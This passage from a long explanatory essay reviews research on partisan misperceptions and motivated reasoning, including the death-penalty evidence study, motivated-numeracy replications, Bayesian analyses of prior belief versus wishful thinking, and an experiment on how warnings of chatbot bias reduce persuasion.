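Polls also differ on whether partisans judge their opponents' morals or their intellect more harshly. Hartman and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 55% of Republicans called Democrats more immoral than the average American, and 47% of Democrats said the same of Republicans. Fewer called the other side more unintelligent (36% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats). But in an Axios poll, members of both parties picked "ignorant" for their opponents more often than "evil".

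The Pew question compares opponents with the average American, which may explain its result. Someone who thinks most people are decent but not very bright could see his opponents as dim without thinking them dimmer than average, while any sign of bad character would set them apart. The lists also measure different things. "Can't be reasoned with" is closer to a charge of bias than of low intelligence, and it is the charge naive realism predicts. So it seems safer to conclude that partisans on both sides think their opponents are unreasonable than that they think them stupid.

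In 2014, Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges found that Democrats and Republicans each attributed their own party's part in political conflict to love of their own side, and the other party's part to hatred. *Misperceptions about out-partisans' democratic values may erode democracy* treats this as a plain mistake about the other side's motives that feeds the conflict. Seeing opponents this way also gives partisans little reason to compromise, since a concession that might satisfy people protecting something they love would only encourage people who act from hate.

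### How accurate these judgements are

Researchers can check partisans' beliefs about their opponents' opinions more easily than their beliefs about motives such as hatred or love of country, which nobody can observe directly. *We're Bad at Understanding Our Political Opponents* (Nautilus, 2024) describes a study of 256 Americans by Bryony Payne and colleagues. Each participant agreed or disagreed with a statement about religious, family or economic values, such as the claim that marriage is sacred. They then saw how another person had answered it and predicted that person's answers to further statements. Participants were right just over half the time about people who had agreed with them and 39% of the time about people who had not, but their confidence was almost the same, at 74% and 72%.

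Participants could give up some of their winnings to see more of the other person's answers, and they bought at least as much information about people who disagreed with them as about those who agreed, so lack of effort doesn't explain the gap. Like-minded people may have been easier to predict because guessing that they share one's other opinions often works. This shortcut fails with opponents, and people seem not to notice that it no longer works. In King's College London's *People are consistently and confidently wrong about those with opposing views*, Payne said that the more confident people are that they understand their opponents, the more likely they are to be wrong.

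Mistakes of this kind are not always symmetrical. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 248 Democrats guessed that Republicans would average 2.16 on a five-point scale of environmental attitudes, but the 252 Republicans averaged 3.73. The Republicans guessed 3.96 for Democrats, who averaged 4.15. The scale measures attitudes, but perhaps the Democrats were thinking of how Republicans vote on climate policy.

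Partisans overestimate how many of their opponents approve of basic moral wrongs. Puryear, Kubin and colleagues (2024), in *People believe political opponents accept blatant moral wrongs, fueling partisan divides*, surveyed about 700 Americans, asking what percentage of each party approved of wrongs such as embezzlement, animal abuse and watching child pornography. On average, people guessed 23% for their opponents and 13% for their own party. According to *People Overestimate Political Opponents' Immorality*, a Scientific American article by three of the researchers, the true figure was below 5% for both parties.

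So people overestimated by at least 18 points for their opponents, but also by at least 8 points for their allies. Nearly half of the error about opponents therefore has nothing to do with partisanship, and the remaining 10 points or so are partisan. Puryear and colleagues note that people tend to inflate estimates of this sort, and when the true percentage is small, there is little room to underestimate it. *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* also found that people exaggerate their own side's views. Some of the apparent moral distance between the camps came from overestimating how strongly typical allies hold the camp's own values.

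Participants might have given answers they didn't believe in order to insult the other party. To check, Puryear and colleagues offered half of the participants a 50-cent bonus for accurate estimates. These people guessed about 3 points lower for their opponents, a difference that could be due to chance. Fifty cents may be too little to stop people from giving insincere answers. Waytz and colleagues, however, found that paying people for accuracy did reduce their tendency to see hatred in the other party.

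### Correcting the picture

If partisans dislike each other because of such errors, correcting the errors should help. In several experiments, Puryear and colleagues introduced participants to a single opponent and told some of them that this person condemned six blatant wrongs. In a sample of 810 people, those who were told this no longer dehumanised the opponent more than an ally. The researchers measured dehumanisation with statements such as that the person lacks self-restraint, "like an animal". Of those who were told, 10% asked for a different partner in a puzzle contest, compared with 17% of the others.

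The effect extended to the opposing party as a whole. In another experiment, people who had read about one opponent who condemned blatant wrongs guessed that 8.5% of the opposing party approved of such wrongs, compared with 15.4% among people who had not. About 80% of participants in a pilot study had expected this kind of information to make no difference. However, the experiments measured only immediate effects. Being told that a stranger opposes child pornography is also unusual, so some participants probably guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

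Alain Cohn and Qingyi Wang corrected two other beliefs, about competence and trustworthiness. *Affective Polarization* (Wang and Cohn, 2025), the registered plan for the experiment, describes the measures. For competence, Democrats and Republicans had five minutes to solve seven arithmetic puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. For trustworthiness, they played a game in which one player can send 25 cents to another, the researchers triple it, and the receiver decides how much to give back.

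In *Can Knowing the Truth Bring Us Closer Together*, Frawley-Panyard (2026) reports that the two parties did about equally well on both measures, but participants believed their own party was about 20% better on each. Seeing the real results shrank this perceived gap by more than 60%, but participants still felt much warmer towards their own party than towards the other.

The correction changed participants' behaviour a little. Participants named the lowest payment they would accept for a ten-minute anonymous online chat. A computer had already drawn a hidden offer at random, and the chat went ahead only if that offer exceeded their price, so they had nothing to gain by naming a false price. Before the correction, they wanted about $1 more to chat with an opponent than with an ally. The correction reduced this gap by 29% for political topics, and Wang (2025) reports nearly the same reduction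 for personal finance and pop culture.

This is good evidence that some of the reluctance to talk to opponents rests on false beliefs about them. We can learn less from it about the objectivity illusion. Ruth could learn that Republicans solve puzzles as well as Democrats and return as many cents to a stranger, and still think Republicans get their views on immigration from propaganda. The unchanged feelings also fit with *Correcting misperceptions of opposing party won't reduce polarization, study finds* (2024), which describes research by Sean Westwood and colleagues. They found that people's beliefs about their opponents' support for political violence and undemocratic practices vary widely over time. Beliefs that change so easily are unlikely to sustain a lasting dislike, and may partly result from it.

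### What happens when people hear that a source is biased

Schwalbe and colleagues could only measure how biased people thought their opponents were. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, assigned that belief at random, using a chatbot in place of a human opponent. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, using an April 2025 model instructed to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

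Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants read nothing, and another quarter read a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. For half of these, the warning also described the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, and included a photograph of him beside Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

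Without a warning, the conversation reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The shorter partisan warning cut this effect by 23% and the longer one by 28%. The share of people who reversed their opinion fell from 34% to 22% with the longer warning. The general warning made no detectable difference. People seem to have ignored warnings of unspecified bias and reacted only when warned of bias against them.

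This does not show that they reasoned badly, because a person who learns that a source leans one way has grounds to give its arguments less weight, as with Martin's distrust of academics. DiGiuseppe and Robison favour motivated reasoning as the explanation, because people who read the longer warning wrote more and argued back more instead of withdrawing from the conversation or dismissing the arguments. But someone who wanted only the truth might also question a slanted source more closely.

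The partisan warnings weakened persuasion whether or not the mistaken belief matched the position of the participant's party, which is harder to reconcile with careful discounting. For example, a Republican who supports rent control and has just read that ChatGPT leans left has reason to trust it more when it says rent control does harm, because he should expect a left-leaning source to say the opposite. The most likely explanation is that many participants noticed that the source was against them but did not consider which way its bias would push on the question they were discussing.

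## Experiments that show both sides the same evidence

Martin suspects that Ruth explains away figures she dislikes. To check, he would need to know how she would have judged the same figures if they had come out the other way, but she has only seen one result. Psychologists avoid this problem by studying many people. They write two versions of the same evidence that differ only in which side they favour, and randomly assign each person to read one. If people judge the evidence more favourably when it suits their side, the side it favours must have influenced their judgement.

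Ditto and colleagues trace this reasoning to a principle in rational choice theory called invariance: a judgement should not change when only irrelevant details change. The detail may be the result of a study, the party behind a policy, or the party of a politician whose behaviour people are judging. The fictitious blog post by Robert Miles, with its two candidates, worked similarly. With this design, people can't defend their ratings by saying that the other side's evidence really is worse. But it usually shows only a group's average behaviour, so it can't identify which individuals are biased. If people rate a welcome study two points higher than an unwelcome one, the ratings alone also don't show whether they were too easy on the first or too hard on the second.

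### The death penalty

The model for these experiments is one that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. They chose 48 Stanford students, half of whom supported the death penalty and thought it deterred murder. The other half opposed it and doubted that it did. Every student read about two invented studies. One compared murder rates in American states before and after they introduced the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. One study suggested that the death penalty reduced murder, and the other suggested that it increased murder. The researchers swapped the results so that the before-and-after comparison supported deterrence for half of the students and contradicted it for the rest.

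Students on both sides thought the study that supported their view was better conducted and more convincing, whichever method it used. Their objections to the other study were often sensible, for example that crime in general might have been rising in those years, but the same objections applied to that method when its results supported their view.

After reading the same mixed evidence, students who supported the death penalty also said they favoured it more than they had at the start, and opponents said they favoured it less. The experiment became famous because this result suggests that giving both sides the same facts can deepen their disagreement.

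Later work has largely supported the finding that people rate evidence in a biased way, but not the finding that reading it pushes the two sides further apart. The evidence for the second finding was weak because Lord and his colleagues relied on students' own reports of how much their views had changed. A student who has just written down several objections to the other side's study may feel more certain without having changed position at all. In a 1993 study by Arthur Miller and colleagues, some participants also reported becoming more extreme, but their opinions before and after reading showed no such shift. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran three much larger experiments, on the death penalty, gun control and the minimum wage, and found no sign that opposing evidence strengthened people's original opinions.

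People can reliably misjudge evidence and yet hardly move apart, as a calculation with the odds form of Bayes' theorem shows. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty thinks it 80% likely that it deters murder, which is odds of 4 to 1, and reads two equally good studies with opposite results. If she treated them evenly, with likelihood ratios of 3 and 1/3, they would cancel out. If she almost ignores the unwelcome study and gives it a ratio of 1/1.2, her odds rise to 10 to 1, or 91%. An opponent who starts at 20% and does the reverse falls to 9%, so the two have clearly polarised. But if each discounts the unwelcome study only slightly, using 2.5 in place of 3, they end at about 83% and 17%. Each has moved three points, which no experiment of this size could detect. A person who reads only the unwelcome study moves towards its conclusion even with the heavier discount.

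### Asking people to be fair

In two experiments published in 2006, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge had students at Stony Brook University read arguments for and against gun control or affirmative action and rate how strong each one was. They urged all the students to put their feelings aside and be as fair and objective as they could.

The students still rated the arguments they agreed with as stronger. They spent longer on the arguments they disagreed with, and the thoughts they wrote down were mostly objections to the other side. When they could choose what to read from a list that named the source of each argument, such as a gun-rights group or a political party, they mostly chose sources on their own side. Opinions also hardened, mainly among students who knew a lot about politics or already held strong views.

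All the students were asked to be fair, so the experiments show that asking did not make them fair. They don't show whether it made the students slightly fairer than they would otherwise have been. Experiments that compare different instructions, including one to consider the opposite, can test that. The result fits Kunda's point that wanting to be right helps only people who have a better method available. A student who already believes she rates arguments on their merits has no reason to change her approach when a researcher asks her to be fair.

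Unlike the death-penalty experiment, Taber and Lodge's used different arguments for the two sides instead of two versions of the same one, which also weakens its evidence of bias. Ditto and colleagues left the paper out of their review for this reason. Someone may support gun control because she has long found the arguments for it strong, in which case her view of the arguments explains her opinion, not the other way round. This can't happen with an invented study, because nobody could have based an earlier opinion on it. Such prior views also don't as easily explain how long students spent on opposing arguments or which sources they chose.

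### Fifty-one experiments together

Ditto and colleagues pooled the experiments that came closest to the death-penalty design. From more than 1,500 articles, chapters and dissertations, they kept American experiments that gave liberals and conservatives closely matched information and asked them to judge the information itself, such as the quality of a study. They excluded experiments that measured only people's general opinion afterwards, because a person who favours the death penalty at the start can reasonably still favour it at the end. The rule was fairly loose, because they counted approval of a policy as a judgement of information. Cohen's welfare experiment therefore stayed in, although a party label gives people some information about a policy.

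The final analysis covered 51 experiments with over 18,000 participants. The average partisan bias was r = 0.245, or a d of about 0.5. That is a clear tendency, but many people still rate the unwelcome version highly. The bias was similar across methods and political topics.

Liberals and conservatives were almost equally biased, at 0.235 and 0.255. A long tradition in psychology gave reason to expect more bias from conservatives, because it links conservatism to dogmatism, a need for order and resistance to change, all of which could make people less willing to accept unwelcome evidence. But Ditto and colleagues point out that most psychologists in this tradition are liberals, who might find conservative bias easier to see than their own. Only 11 of the 48 articles that met the team's criteria reported enough to compare the two sides. The team asked the researchers behind the other 37 for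 the numbers, but for ten of these the data were gone or nobody replied.

Jonathan Baron and John Jost objected that these designs cannot show that the two sides are equally biased. According to Ditto et al., Baron and Jost argued that researchers had chosen a small set of issues likely to provoke both sides equally, which produced the equal results. They also argued that judging new evidence by one's existing beliefs is rational, so the experiments did not measure bias, and that psychologists are too eager to treat the two sides as equivalent.

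Ditto et al. reply that most of the researchers never meant to compare liberals with conservatives, so they had no reason to choose issues that would make the two sides look equally biased. The issues were also varied, including abortion, gun control, health care, global warming, immigration, taxes and same-sex marriage. Ditto et al. also argue that a fair comparison has to give both sides an equal stake, and that an equal stake does not guarantee equal bias. Democrats and Republicans could be equally loyal to their parties, but Democrats might judge a policy by its contents while Republicans judged it by its party label. The experiments would have detected this difference if it existed.

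This is a good reply to the charge that the researchers rigged the result. But it supports only the conclusion that liberals and conservatives bend evidence by a similar amount when it threatens them to a similar degree, which is narrower than "both sides are equally biased". Ditto et al. more or less accept this when they say that their list may not represent all political issues and that bias probably varies by topic and period. In a particular decade, one side could still face more unwelcome evidence, or take more of its news from unreliable sources, and so hold more false beliefs.

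The objection that this bias is rational is harder to answer. Ditto et al. compare their experiments with those on sexism, in which people rate the same essay lower when they think a woman wrote it. They argue that psychologists accept this as bias and so should accept the political version too. Most of the lay people they asked also thought such results showed bias. But the comparison is inexact, because a surprising result can be a sign that a study went wrong, whereas the writer's sex is not evidence of an essay's quality. Separating the effect of people's wishes from that of their prior beliefs takes a different kind of experiment.

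Later evidence also points towards equal bias. Brian Guay and Christopher Johnston studied whether conservatives reason in a more partisan way than liberals and concluded that there was "little evidence for the asymmetry hypothesis", as quoted by Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues, who re-examined the study.

### A problem with a right answer

No study of the death penalty has a correct rating, so it is impossible to say how far anyone's rating was from the truth. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, avoided this by giving people a problem with one correct answer. Participants read that researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes. Some patients used the cream for two weeks and others did not, and the participants saw how many in each group got better or worse:

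| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Patients who did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

*One version of the table. Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than those who did not.*

The number 223 tends to stand out, and two comparisons with it are misleading. It is about three times the 75 people who used the cream and got worse, which makes the cream seem to work, but this ignores the people who did not use the cream, many of whom also got better. It is also about twice the 107 who got better without the cream, which makes the cream seem better than doing nothing. But more than twice as many people used the cream as did not, so more of them would have recovered even if the cream did nothing. More of them also got worse.

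The right comparison is between the rates of improvement:

- With the cream, 223 of 223 + 75 = 298 patients got better, which is 74.8%.
- Without it, 107 of 107 + 21 = 128 patients got better, which is 83.6%.

People who used the cream were therefore about nine percentage points less likely to get better. About three patients improved for each one who got worse with the cream, compared with about five without it.

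Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would lead to the wrong answer. They made a second version of the problem by swapping the column headings, which made the cream effective. Two more versions used the same numbers but compared cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns with cities that had not. The columns showed how many cities had more or less crime in the following year. In one version the ban reduced crime, as liberals tend to expect, and in the other it increased crime, as conservatives tend to expect. Each of the 1,111 American adults in the study saw one of the four versions.

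Overall, 59% of them gave the wrong answer, which is worse than random guessing. The researchers also used nine questions to test everyone's *numeracy*, the ability and willingness to reason with numbers. Numeracy helped on the skin cream problem, but only 48% of people in the top half for numeracy got it right, compared with 75% of those in about the top tenth. Liberals and conservatives did equally well.

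On the gun ban question, people were more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics, and this gap was larger among people who were good with numbers. The researchers used a statistical model to compare people who answered seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly with people who answered three. Among the low scorers, partisans who would welcome the correct answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than partisans who would not. Among the high scorers, the difference was 45 points.

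Kahan and colleagues attribute this to when people stop thinking. A liberal who sees the version in which the ban really increases crime will use the shortcut and conclude that the ban works. Because she expected that answer, she stops and gets it wrong, however good she is at arithmetic. If she sees the version in which the ban really reduces crime, the shortcut makes the ban look like a failure. That gives her a reason to look again, but she will find the correct answer only if she is good with numbers. The estimates fit this account. High-scoring liberals beat low-scoring liberals by 32 points when the right answer was welcome, and by only 11 points, which could be chance, when it was unwelcome. For conservatives the figures were 21 and 3. If partisans had ticked the answer they liked without looking at the numbers, low scorers would have done as well as high scorers whenever that answer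 was correct.

According to the theory of *identity-protective cognition*, people read evidence in ways that keep them in good standing with their groups. One person's opinion of gun laws has almost no effect on crime, but a conservative who tells his friends that gun bans work may lose their trust. It can therefore be in his interest to reach the conclusion his friends share, even though everyone is worse off when whole groups do this. If the theory is right, teaching people more mathematics will not end political disputes about facts, and may even make each side better at defending its position.

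That is a large conclusion to draw from this experiment. The 20-point difference between 45 and 25 has a margin of error of 16 points either way, so the true difference could be as low as 4. The evidence about people with high numeracy is also limited. If about a tenth of the participants scored seven or more, those roughly 110 people were divided among four versions of the problem and two political sides, leaving about 14 in each group.

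### Does skill with numbers make the bias worse?

Many researchers have repeated the table problem, but they disagree about how often the original result has reappeared. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, list four successful repetitions, including one by Kahan and Ellen Peters themselves with 1,596 people and one in Australia on climate change. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count only one success by an independent team, the Australian one, along with six failures and three mixed results.

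This disagreement is partly about words. Researchers use "motivated numeracy" to mean both that people misread tables that contradict their politics and that numerate people do so more. Connor and colleagues report that they reproduced "the motivated numeracy effect" but found no greater polarisation among numerate people, a result others would call a failure to replicate. It is clearer to ask separately whether the bias appeared and whether it grew with numeracy.

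Connor and colleagues asked 746 people, most of them British, whether a strict immigration policy made new arrivals more or less radical, based on a table with the same numbers Kahan and colleagues had used. The bias appeared again. Participants with egalitarian views were generally better at the problem, but they lost this advantage when the table showed that the strict policy worked. The bias did not grow with numeracy, but the researchers could afford fewer than half of the 1,600 people they had planned for, so they could easily have missed a small effect. Their numeracy test was also easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, so it could not clearly separate the very numerate, who stood out in the original study, from the fairly numerate. All the participants also spent ten minutes researching either the topic or a medical one online before they saw the table. This might have changed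 how they approached the problem, though their overall accuracy was about the same as in the original.

The smallest attempt is also the most disputed. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) found the general bias but wrote that they had failed to replicate the finding that it grows with numeracy. In emails published in a statistics blog post, *Failure of failure to replicate*, Kahan objected to the word "replicate" because they had tested only 55 people, few of them conservatives. Ballarini agreed that the paper should have used another word and said that the missing effect was probably due to differences between the studies. Sloman conceded that they had too few conservatives to test more than half of the hypothesis. But he stood by the report, arguing that each person had solved more problems and that the results showed a systematic pattern, not random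 noise.

Kahan was right that a sample of 55 people, nearly all on one side, cannot show that an effect is absent. The study's more useful finding is that when participants had to weigh competing interpretations of the table before answering, the numerate ones were more likely than the others to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. This suggests that skill with numbers can help people accept unwelcome evidence, at least when they are shown the correct interpretation.

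Larger studies avoid the problem that Kahan complained of. Persson, Andersson and colleagues repeated the original experiment on a large scale in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). Stagnaro and colleagues class its results as mixed, so the replication does not settle whether the bias grows with numeracy.

Stagnaro and colleagues then tried to answer the remaining objection, that the failures came from samples of volunteers who were not typical Americans. They used a probability sample, selecting people at random from the population instead of accepting whoever signed up. Before starting, they checked with one of the original researchers that this panel was representative enough. Each of the 2,355 participants saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, with the same numbers as in the original.

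Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people were also more likely to get it right, but their advantage was almost the same whether the answer was welcome or unwelcome (coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110). On gun control, the topic of the original study, the political gap was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half. This is the reverse of the original pattern, although the difference could be due to chance. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original one, and that could also be due to chance.

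On gun control alone, the new study is no more precise than the old one, because only about 470 people saw the gun-control table, slightly fewer than the 550 or so who saw it in the original. But the theory of identity-protective cognition should apply to any issue that divides the parties as sharply as these five, and across all five the effect was almost exactly zero.

Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, complicate this slightly. Among 1,000 American online workers, the bias grew with numeracy when they classified people by their prior opinion on whether gun control reduces crime, but not when they classified people by party and ideology. If this result is right, numerate people may be protecting an opinion about guns rather than their membership of a political group. Or they may rely more on what they already think they know,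 which need not involve wanting a particular answer. Yu and Opfer published their analysis plan only after looking at data from 429 of the participants, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies much on it.

### The part that survives

Most of these studies, including the large ones, still find the bias, but its size varies. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, found it among British participants who read about the effect of Muslim prayer rooms on support for extremism. They also describe a Swedish-led study on refugees, in which 69% of people answered correctly when the answer fitted their beliefs and 51% when it did not. That gap is about twice the one Stagnaro and colleagues found. But in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 Democrats and Republicans read tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine,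 and the two parties did about equally well on every one. These topics were bitterly partisan, so fierce public argument about a topic does not always lead people to misread a table about it.

The finding that the bias grows with numerical skill has not held up in its well-known form. It appeared in the original study and a few replications, but Persson and colleagues got mixed results, and the probability sample showed no sign of it across five issues. The evidence does not quite rule out a small effect, or an effect on some topics. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, for example, reports a clear bias on climate change but inconclusive results on whether numeracy made it stronger or weaker. Taber and Lodge's finding that opinions hardened most among the politically knowledgeable is a separate claim, because knowing a lot about politics is not the same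 as being good with numbers.

In the probability sample, numerate people read both kinds of table more accurately, but the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers was as wide for them as for anyone else, so it would be a mistake to conclude that education cures the bias. If Ruth is good with numbers, she is more likely than most people to read a table about immigrants and crime correctly, even when it proves her wrong. But she is still more likely to read it correctly when it proves her right, and the difference is about as large for her as it is for Martin.

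## Experiments that separate wishful reasoning from prior belief

When a table about immigrants and crime contradicts what someone believes, they may misread it because they want to keep their opinion, or they may suspect a mistake, as a careful person would with any surprising result. Tappin and colleagues, and Druckman and McGrath, point out that the usual experiments cannot tell these reactions apart. This is a serious problem because people with no wish either way can still disagree sharply about a study's quality.

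### Doubting a study without a wish

Suppose a study reports that a policy works. Half of all studies of this kind are sound, and a sound study always gets the right answer. The other half are so badly done that they get the right answer only half the time, by chance. Helen and Omar do not care whether the policy works. Helen has seen good evidence that it works and thinks it 90% likely to, while Omar has seen good evidence that it doesn't and thinks it 10% likely to.

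Out of 100 such studies, 50 sound and 50 unsound, Helen expects 45 of the sound ones and 25 of the unsound ones to report that the policy works. Since 45 of those 70 favourable reports are sound, she thinks this study has a 64% chance of being sound. Omar expects favourable reports from only 5 of the sound studies and also 25 of the unsound ones, so he puts the chance at 5/30, or 17%. The same method gives their new opinions of the policy, and what they would have thought if the study had found the opposite.

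| Reader | Result of the study | Chance that the study is sound | Chance that the policy works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helen (90% beforehand) | Policy works | 64% | 96% |
| Helen (90% beforehand) | Policy fails | 17% | 75% |
| Omar (10% beforehand) | Policy works | 17% | 25% |
| Omar (10% beforehand) | Policy fails | 64% | 4% |

*Both readers apply Bayes' theorem correctly. Each thought the study 50% likely to be sound before seeing its result.*

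Both readers moved towards the favourable study and gave it the same weight, because such a study is three times as probable if the policy works as if it fails. Yet Helen thinks it is probably a good study and Omar thinks it is probably a bad one. If an experimenter showed a favourable version to one group of Helens and an unfavourable version to another, the two groups' ratings would differ by 47 percentage points. Lord, Ross and Lepper found the same pattern in their death-penalty experiment, but here prior belief produces it without wishful reasoning.

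Tappin and colleagues call the flaw a violation of "excludability" because changing a study's result changes both how surprising and how welcome it is. This objection applies less to the skin-cream problem because its table has one correct reading, although people may reasonably double-check a surprising calculation.

The example also weakens the reply by Ditto et al. that someone who grades every study by its fit with his beliefs could never learn that he was wrong. Omar grades studies this way, yet three favourable ones in a row, each with its own 50% chance of being sound, would raise his estimate from 10% to 75%. Druckman and McGrath offer a better test. They count reasoning as directional when a person's belief about a question determines how much weight he gives new information on it. Omar's reasoning is not directional by this test. Experiments that ask participants only how good a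 study is cannot show whether the same is true of them.

In practice, too, how people rate evidence can differ from how much it changes their beliefs. In a 1987 experiment by Ziva Kunda, women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other people of research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease, but they still raised their estimates of their own risk substantially.

### Working out how far people should move

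One solution is to give people evidence whose strength they know, so that researchers can calculate the correct response. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, had 501 Americans judge how likely 16 political statements were to be true, such as that unemployment had fallen to a 17-year low under Trump. After each judgement, participants saw a signal, "true" or "false", which they knew was right two times out of three. Later they judged the statements again. Someone who thinks a statement is 60% likely to be true should move to 75% after "true" and 43% after "false". If she moves too far after welcome signals, or not far enough after unwelcome ones, her prior belief can't explain the error, because the calculation already includes it.

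The researchers tested whether reflective people are more biased, as the original finding about numeracy had suggested. They measured reflection with puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In this study and a second one, people who did better on the puzzles ended up closer to the correct answer and showed little sign of being more politically biased. But a one-word signal of known accuracy, such as "false", gives people who are good at finding flaws in arguments little chance to use that skill.

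In *Reasoning about climate change*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023) measured people's existing beliefs about the climate, then showed them real arguments for and against human-caused global warming. Some had to judge the arguments under time pressure while keeping something else in mind. People who could think for longer made judgements that fitted their earlier beliefs more closely. Once those beliefs were accounted for, extra thinking did not increase the influence of party. Helen and Omar would behave the same way, since it takes some thought to notice that a claim conflicts with what one knows. So might a person defending a belief she wants to keep, so the result counts against one version of the motivated account but does not refute it.

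### Wanting one winner and expecting the other

Before the 2016 election, many supporters of Donald Trump expected Hillary Clinton to win, so a poll that put her ahead was unwelcome but matched their expectations. For *The Heart Trumps the Head*, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017) recruited 900 Americans online and analysed the answers of 811, half of whom wanted one candidate to win and expected the other to. Each person moved a pointer along a line between the candidates' names to show who they thought would win. They then read a passage about national polls, with a bar chart, suggesting that either Clinton or Trump was likely to win, and moved the pointer again. There were enough close polls to make both versions believable.

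People moved further towards polls that favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not they had expected that candidate to win. They also moved further towards polls that contradicted their expectations, whereas people who cling to prior beliefs would do the opposite. Much of this second effect came from people who began almost certain and so had little room to become more so. Among the 370 who began less sure, the median movement was 3.1 points out of 100 towards welcome polls and 0.7 towards unwelcome ones. Whether they had expected the poll result made almost no difference (1.8 points if expected, 2.0 if surprising).

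This is good evidence that the wish had its own effect, because expectations about the winner cannot explain it. But the effect was small, and the researchers did not assign the wishes at random, so Trump's supporters may have differed from Clinton's in other relevant ways. If Trump's supporters thought that pollsters undercounted his voters, they had good reason to be impressed by a poll that put him ahead. This would explain the whole result only if Clinton's supporters had the opposite suspicion, because they leaned towards welcome polls about as much as Trump's supporters did once the researchers excluded everyone who began nearly certain.

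It can also be hard to tell what a person wishes. Cass Sunstein and colleagues found that people who believed strongly in man-made climate change adjusted their beliefs more when told that warming would be worse than they had thought. This looks like the effect of a prior belief, but Tappin and colleagues suggest that committed activists may welcome such news because it proves them right. People's wishes are easier to identify in studies of election forecasts, since few people want their own candidate to lose just to be proved right.

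### A message that contains no information

Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, removed the influence of prior beliefs by sending people messages from which a rational person could learn nothing. One question gave the American murder rate in 2008, the year before Barack Obama became president, as 54 per million people, and asked for the rate in 2016. Participants had to choose a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low, the median of their beliefs. They then read that the true answer was above or below their guess. The message came from either "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong, and participants estimated the chance that it came from True News.

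Suppose a Republican guesses 60 and reads that the answer is higher. By her own account there is a 50% chance that the answer is above 60, in which case True News would send this message. There is also a 50% chance that it is below 60, in which case Fake News would send it. The message is therefore equally probable from either source and tells her nothing about which one sent it. Thaler's model adds one term to Bayes' theorem:

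odds after the message = odds before × likelihood ratio × pull of the wish

Because the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, any consistent difference between welcome and unwelcome messages must come from the last term. The design also rules out other habits that can look like wishful thinking, such as overweighting one's prior belief or underweighting new evidence, because these would affect both messages equally.

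The experiment ran in June 2018 with 987 Americans who passed the attention checks. On nine political topics, including crime, refugees, gun laws and racial discrimination, people thought messages that suited their party were about 62% likely to be true, compared with about 53% for messages that did not. The gap appeared for eight of the nine topics and was wider among stronger partisans. Trust in messages about neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, fell in between, so people seem to have been both too trusting of welcome messages and too suspicious of unwelcome ones. A second experiment a year later gave the same result.

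On political topics, people also trusted the false messages about 6 points more than the true ones. Thaler's explanation is that wishes had already distorted their guesses. A Republican who wants to think that crime soared under Obama will tend to guess too high, so the true message is that the figure is lower than her guess, and the false message, that it is higher, is the one she would rather believe. If Thaler is right, wishes and prior beliefs are harder to separate. In the example, Helen's and Omar's priors were assumed to come from good evidence. Real priors may come partly from earlier wishes, and a person who reasons correctly from them will still reach the wrong conclusion.

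The experiment's weak point is that people may have guessed numbers less partisan than their real beliefs, which would give them honest grounds for trusting the welcome message. A Republican who suspects that the rate was about 70 might say 60 because the question has just mentioned 54. Thaler accepts that such guesses could produce the result, and suggests that the second screen might make people think harder and so reach a more partisan view. However, people spent about 15 seconds on both welcome and unwelcome messages, which is evidence against that suggestion. Some participants may also have taken "Fake News" to mean news biased against their party. Thaler found no sign of this in how they revised their guesses, but the data were too imprecise to rule it out.

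### Loyalties made in the laboratory

Democrats and Republicans have spent years reading different news, so no experiment on them can fully separate loyalty from knowledge. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, instead created new loyalties by randomly assigning identities in two experiments with 1,411 American online workers. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, more than 600 people took a sham personality test that placed them on Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. They then judged whether statements were true, some flattering to Spain (for instance, that it has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece) and some flattering to Greece.

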